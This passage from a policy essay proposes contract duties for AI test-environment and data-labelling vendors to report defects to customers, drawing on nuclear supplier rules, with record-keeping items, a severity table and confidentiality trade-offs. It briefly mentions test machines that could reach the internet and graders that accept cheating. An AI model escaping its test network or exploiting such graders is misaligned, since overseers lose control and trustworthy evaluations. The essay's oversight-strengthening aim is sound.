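Contracts with outside testers usually require the tester to notify a customer if something goes wrong during that customer's own test. After the incidents at Irregular, SC Media published a commentary proposing that the duty also cover shared test environments. A tester that found a serious fault in a shared environment while working for someone else would have to tell every customer whose tests ran there.

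A customer would receive notice only of a material defect in a configuration, program or service that its own runs had used. The notice would include those runs and their dates, the protection that failed, whether the model had contacted outside networks, what evidence the tester had examined and what evidence was still missing. A customer could also ask the tester to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

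To do this, the tester needs a dated record of each run containing:

- the version of the test environment
- the network access that was actually in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and the safeguards switched on or off
- whether customers shared the equipment
- a reference to the stored evidence

The second item would have mattered most at Irregular. A record copied from the plan would have shown a sealed network, because Anthropic had expected one. The tester has to measure what the machine can reach and save the result.

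A tester can do all this without revealing another customer's confidential information, but it must start keeping records before anything goes wrong. SC Media lists what otherwise prevents a tester from answering questions later: logs expire, the team that ran the test doesn't manage the environment, and nobody recorded which runs used a changed setting. A customer too small to repeat Anthropic's search may have no other way to find out whether a fault affected it.

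The same right would be useful for training data, with batches of labels in place of runs and the guideline's version number in place of the environment's.

### Minimum terms for a labelling contract

A short set of terms could combine the nuclear duty to report with the records that testers would need. In plain words, it might read:

1. **Trigger.** The vendor will report any fault in the instructions, grader or software, whoever wrote them. It will report any error that several labellers share, and any error at all in the subjects that the developer has listed as sensitive.
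2. **Deadline.** The vendor will send a first notice within two working days of anyone on the project noticing the fault, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. A full account will follow within ten working days. These duties continue after the contract ends.
3. **Contact.** The notice will go to two named people at the developer, one who manages the data and one on the safety staff. Labellers may also write to them directly.
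4. **Records.** For every item, the vendor will record the batch, the date, a code for the labeller and the versions of the instructions and software. It will keep these records for five years and, when asked, list all the items that a fault may have affected within three working days.
5. **No penalty.** If the vendor reports a fault on time, the developer will still pay for the sound part of the batch and for any work that followed its own faulty instructions. The vendor will replace other faulty work at its own cost. Neither company will punish a labeller for an honest report.
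6. **Subcontractors.** The vendor will include these terms in its contracts with every company it uses on the project.

The first term is deliberately broader than the nuclear definition of a deviation, which doesn't include a part that matches a faulty specification, though Part 21 covers some such cases under other headings. At GlobalLogic, the disputed rule against skipping came from Google, so a vendor that had to report only departures from its customer's instructions would have had nothing to report, however many raters objected.

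In the heart-medicine example, if the developer's list included health, the supplier would have had to send the notice by day 13, one day before training began, even with a weekend in between. The notice would have gone straight to a member of the safety staff, so escalation time would have been zero. The monthly quality report could have continued as before.

The fifth term removes much of the financial reason to hide defects. The hypothetical vendor with 1,000 spam answers would pay about $25,000 whether it reported them or quietly replaced them, and reporting them would no longer put the whole $600,000 payment at risk.

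The terms would not protect the vendor's next contract, because a developer could pay in full and still give the next order to a competitor. The developer could promise to keep buying for three months after a prompt report, but it would then be committed to a vendor whose work it might have good reason to distrust. Individual labellers would still depend on the vendor to keep its promises, which Sama's workers had little reason to expect.

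A contract would also lack a regulator to enforce it. The NRC can inspect a supplier's records whether or not the supplier's customers want it to, but a developer would have to arrange audits itself. It could usefully compare the vendor's internal chat messages with the notices the vendor sent. If labellers had discussed a contradictory guideline for three weeks and the developer had heard nothing, the vendor would have to explain why it hadn't reported the problem.

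### Too many reports

The main objection to copying the nuclear rule is that defects are far more common in labels than in reactor parts. Suppose a developer buys a million ratings a month and 3 per cent are wrong, which one GlobalLogic worker said was the most their project allowed. If the vendor's reviewers check 5 per cent of the ratings and recognise every error they see, they will find 1,500 of the 30,000 errors each month. Reading a report on each for five minutes would take 125 hours, most of one person's working month. Nearly all the reports would be about trivial mistakes, and the reader would soon stop paying attention, much as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms about its environments.

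Nuclear suppliers avoid this by reporting only the faults that could be dangerous. Their customers make that possible by identifying which parts matter for safety before anyone delivers them. A developer could do the same with its list of sensitive subjects and then sort reports by severity, as the EU's code does with incidents:

| Severity | Example | Who hears of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
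| Single error, ordinary subject | A misjudged answer about a film plot | Data staff, as part of a count | Monthly |
| Shared fault, ordinary subject | Two guidelines that disagree about emojis | Data staff; safety staff get a weekly list | Two working days |
| Possible effect on safety | An error about medicine doses, or a grader that accepts cheating | Data staff and the safety contact | Two working days |
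| Danger under way | A test machine that can reach the internet | The safety contact, by phone | The same day |

If one in 100 of the 1,500 errors involves a listed subject and there are five serious faults in instructions or software, the safety contact gets 20 urgent reports a month. This is manageable, but it relies on the vendor's reviewers to sort the errors correctly, and they may not know what the model is for. Under the nuclear rule, a supplier that can't judge a fault passes it on. If reviewers were unsure about one in ten of the remaining errors and sent those too, the safety contact would get about 150 more reports a month, which would take about 12 hours to read.

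A vendor may also be tempted to classify faults as minor to avoid attention. Part 21 deals with this by making suppliers keep even the evaluations that found no hazard. A labelling vendor could log every fault it classed as minor, with a sentence explaining each decision, and the developer's safety staff could read some of the entries each month, starting with subjects where mistakes can do serious harm.

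Matters of judgement are harder to sort. An engineer can measure whether a relay closes in time, but there may be no correct answer to whether a chatbot's reply was too blunt. A vendor that reported every disagreement between raters would report differences in taste that the developer had paid to collect. The contract can avoid most of this by requiring notice of problems that someone can check, such as whether two instructions contradict each other, whether a labeller copied from a chatbot, or whether the software swapped the answers. It should also cover a labeller's objection that a rule rewards something dangerous. These objections will be rare enough for a person to read each one.

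A vendor that tells other customers about a defect may breach confidentiality. Most labels belong to a single developer, so there is often nobody else to tell. The difficulty arises when customers share something, such as a training environment, an instruction template or a labeller. If a vendor removes someone for using AI on one developer's project, and that person also worked for two other developers, all three have a reason to recheck that person's ratings. The vendor could send them a notice that lists the affected items under a code instead of the labeller's name, since the labeller may be innocent.

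Specialised environment vendors typically have between one and three customers, so a developer that receives a warning can often guess which competitor found the fault, even if the vendor leaves out the name. It may also learn something from the competitor's use of that environment. Customers could accept this risk when they sign, in return for warnings about the faults that other customers find. A developer that wants complete secrecy could instead pay four to five times as much for an exclusive environment, but then no other customer would find faults in it.

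Another reason vendors' lawyers may resist early notices is that a customer could use them as evidence in a lawsuit. The EU's code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a contract could include a similar clause for defect reports. The clause would not prevent a lawsuit, but it would make it easier for a vendor's manager to send a notice on the second day, before anyone knew whose fault the defect was.
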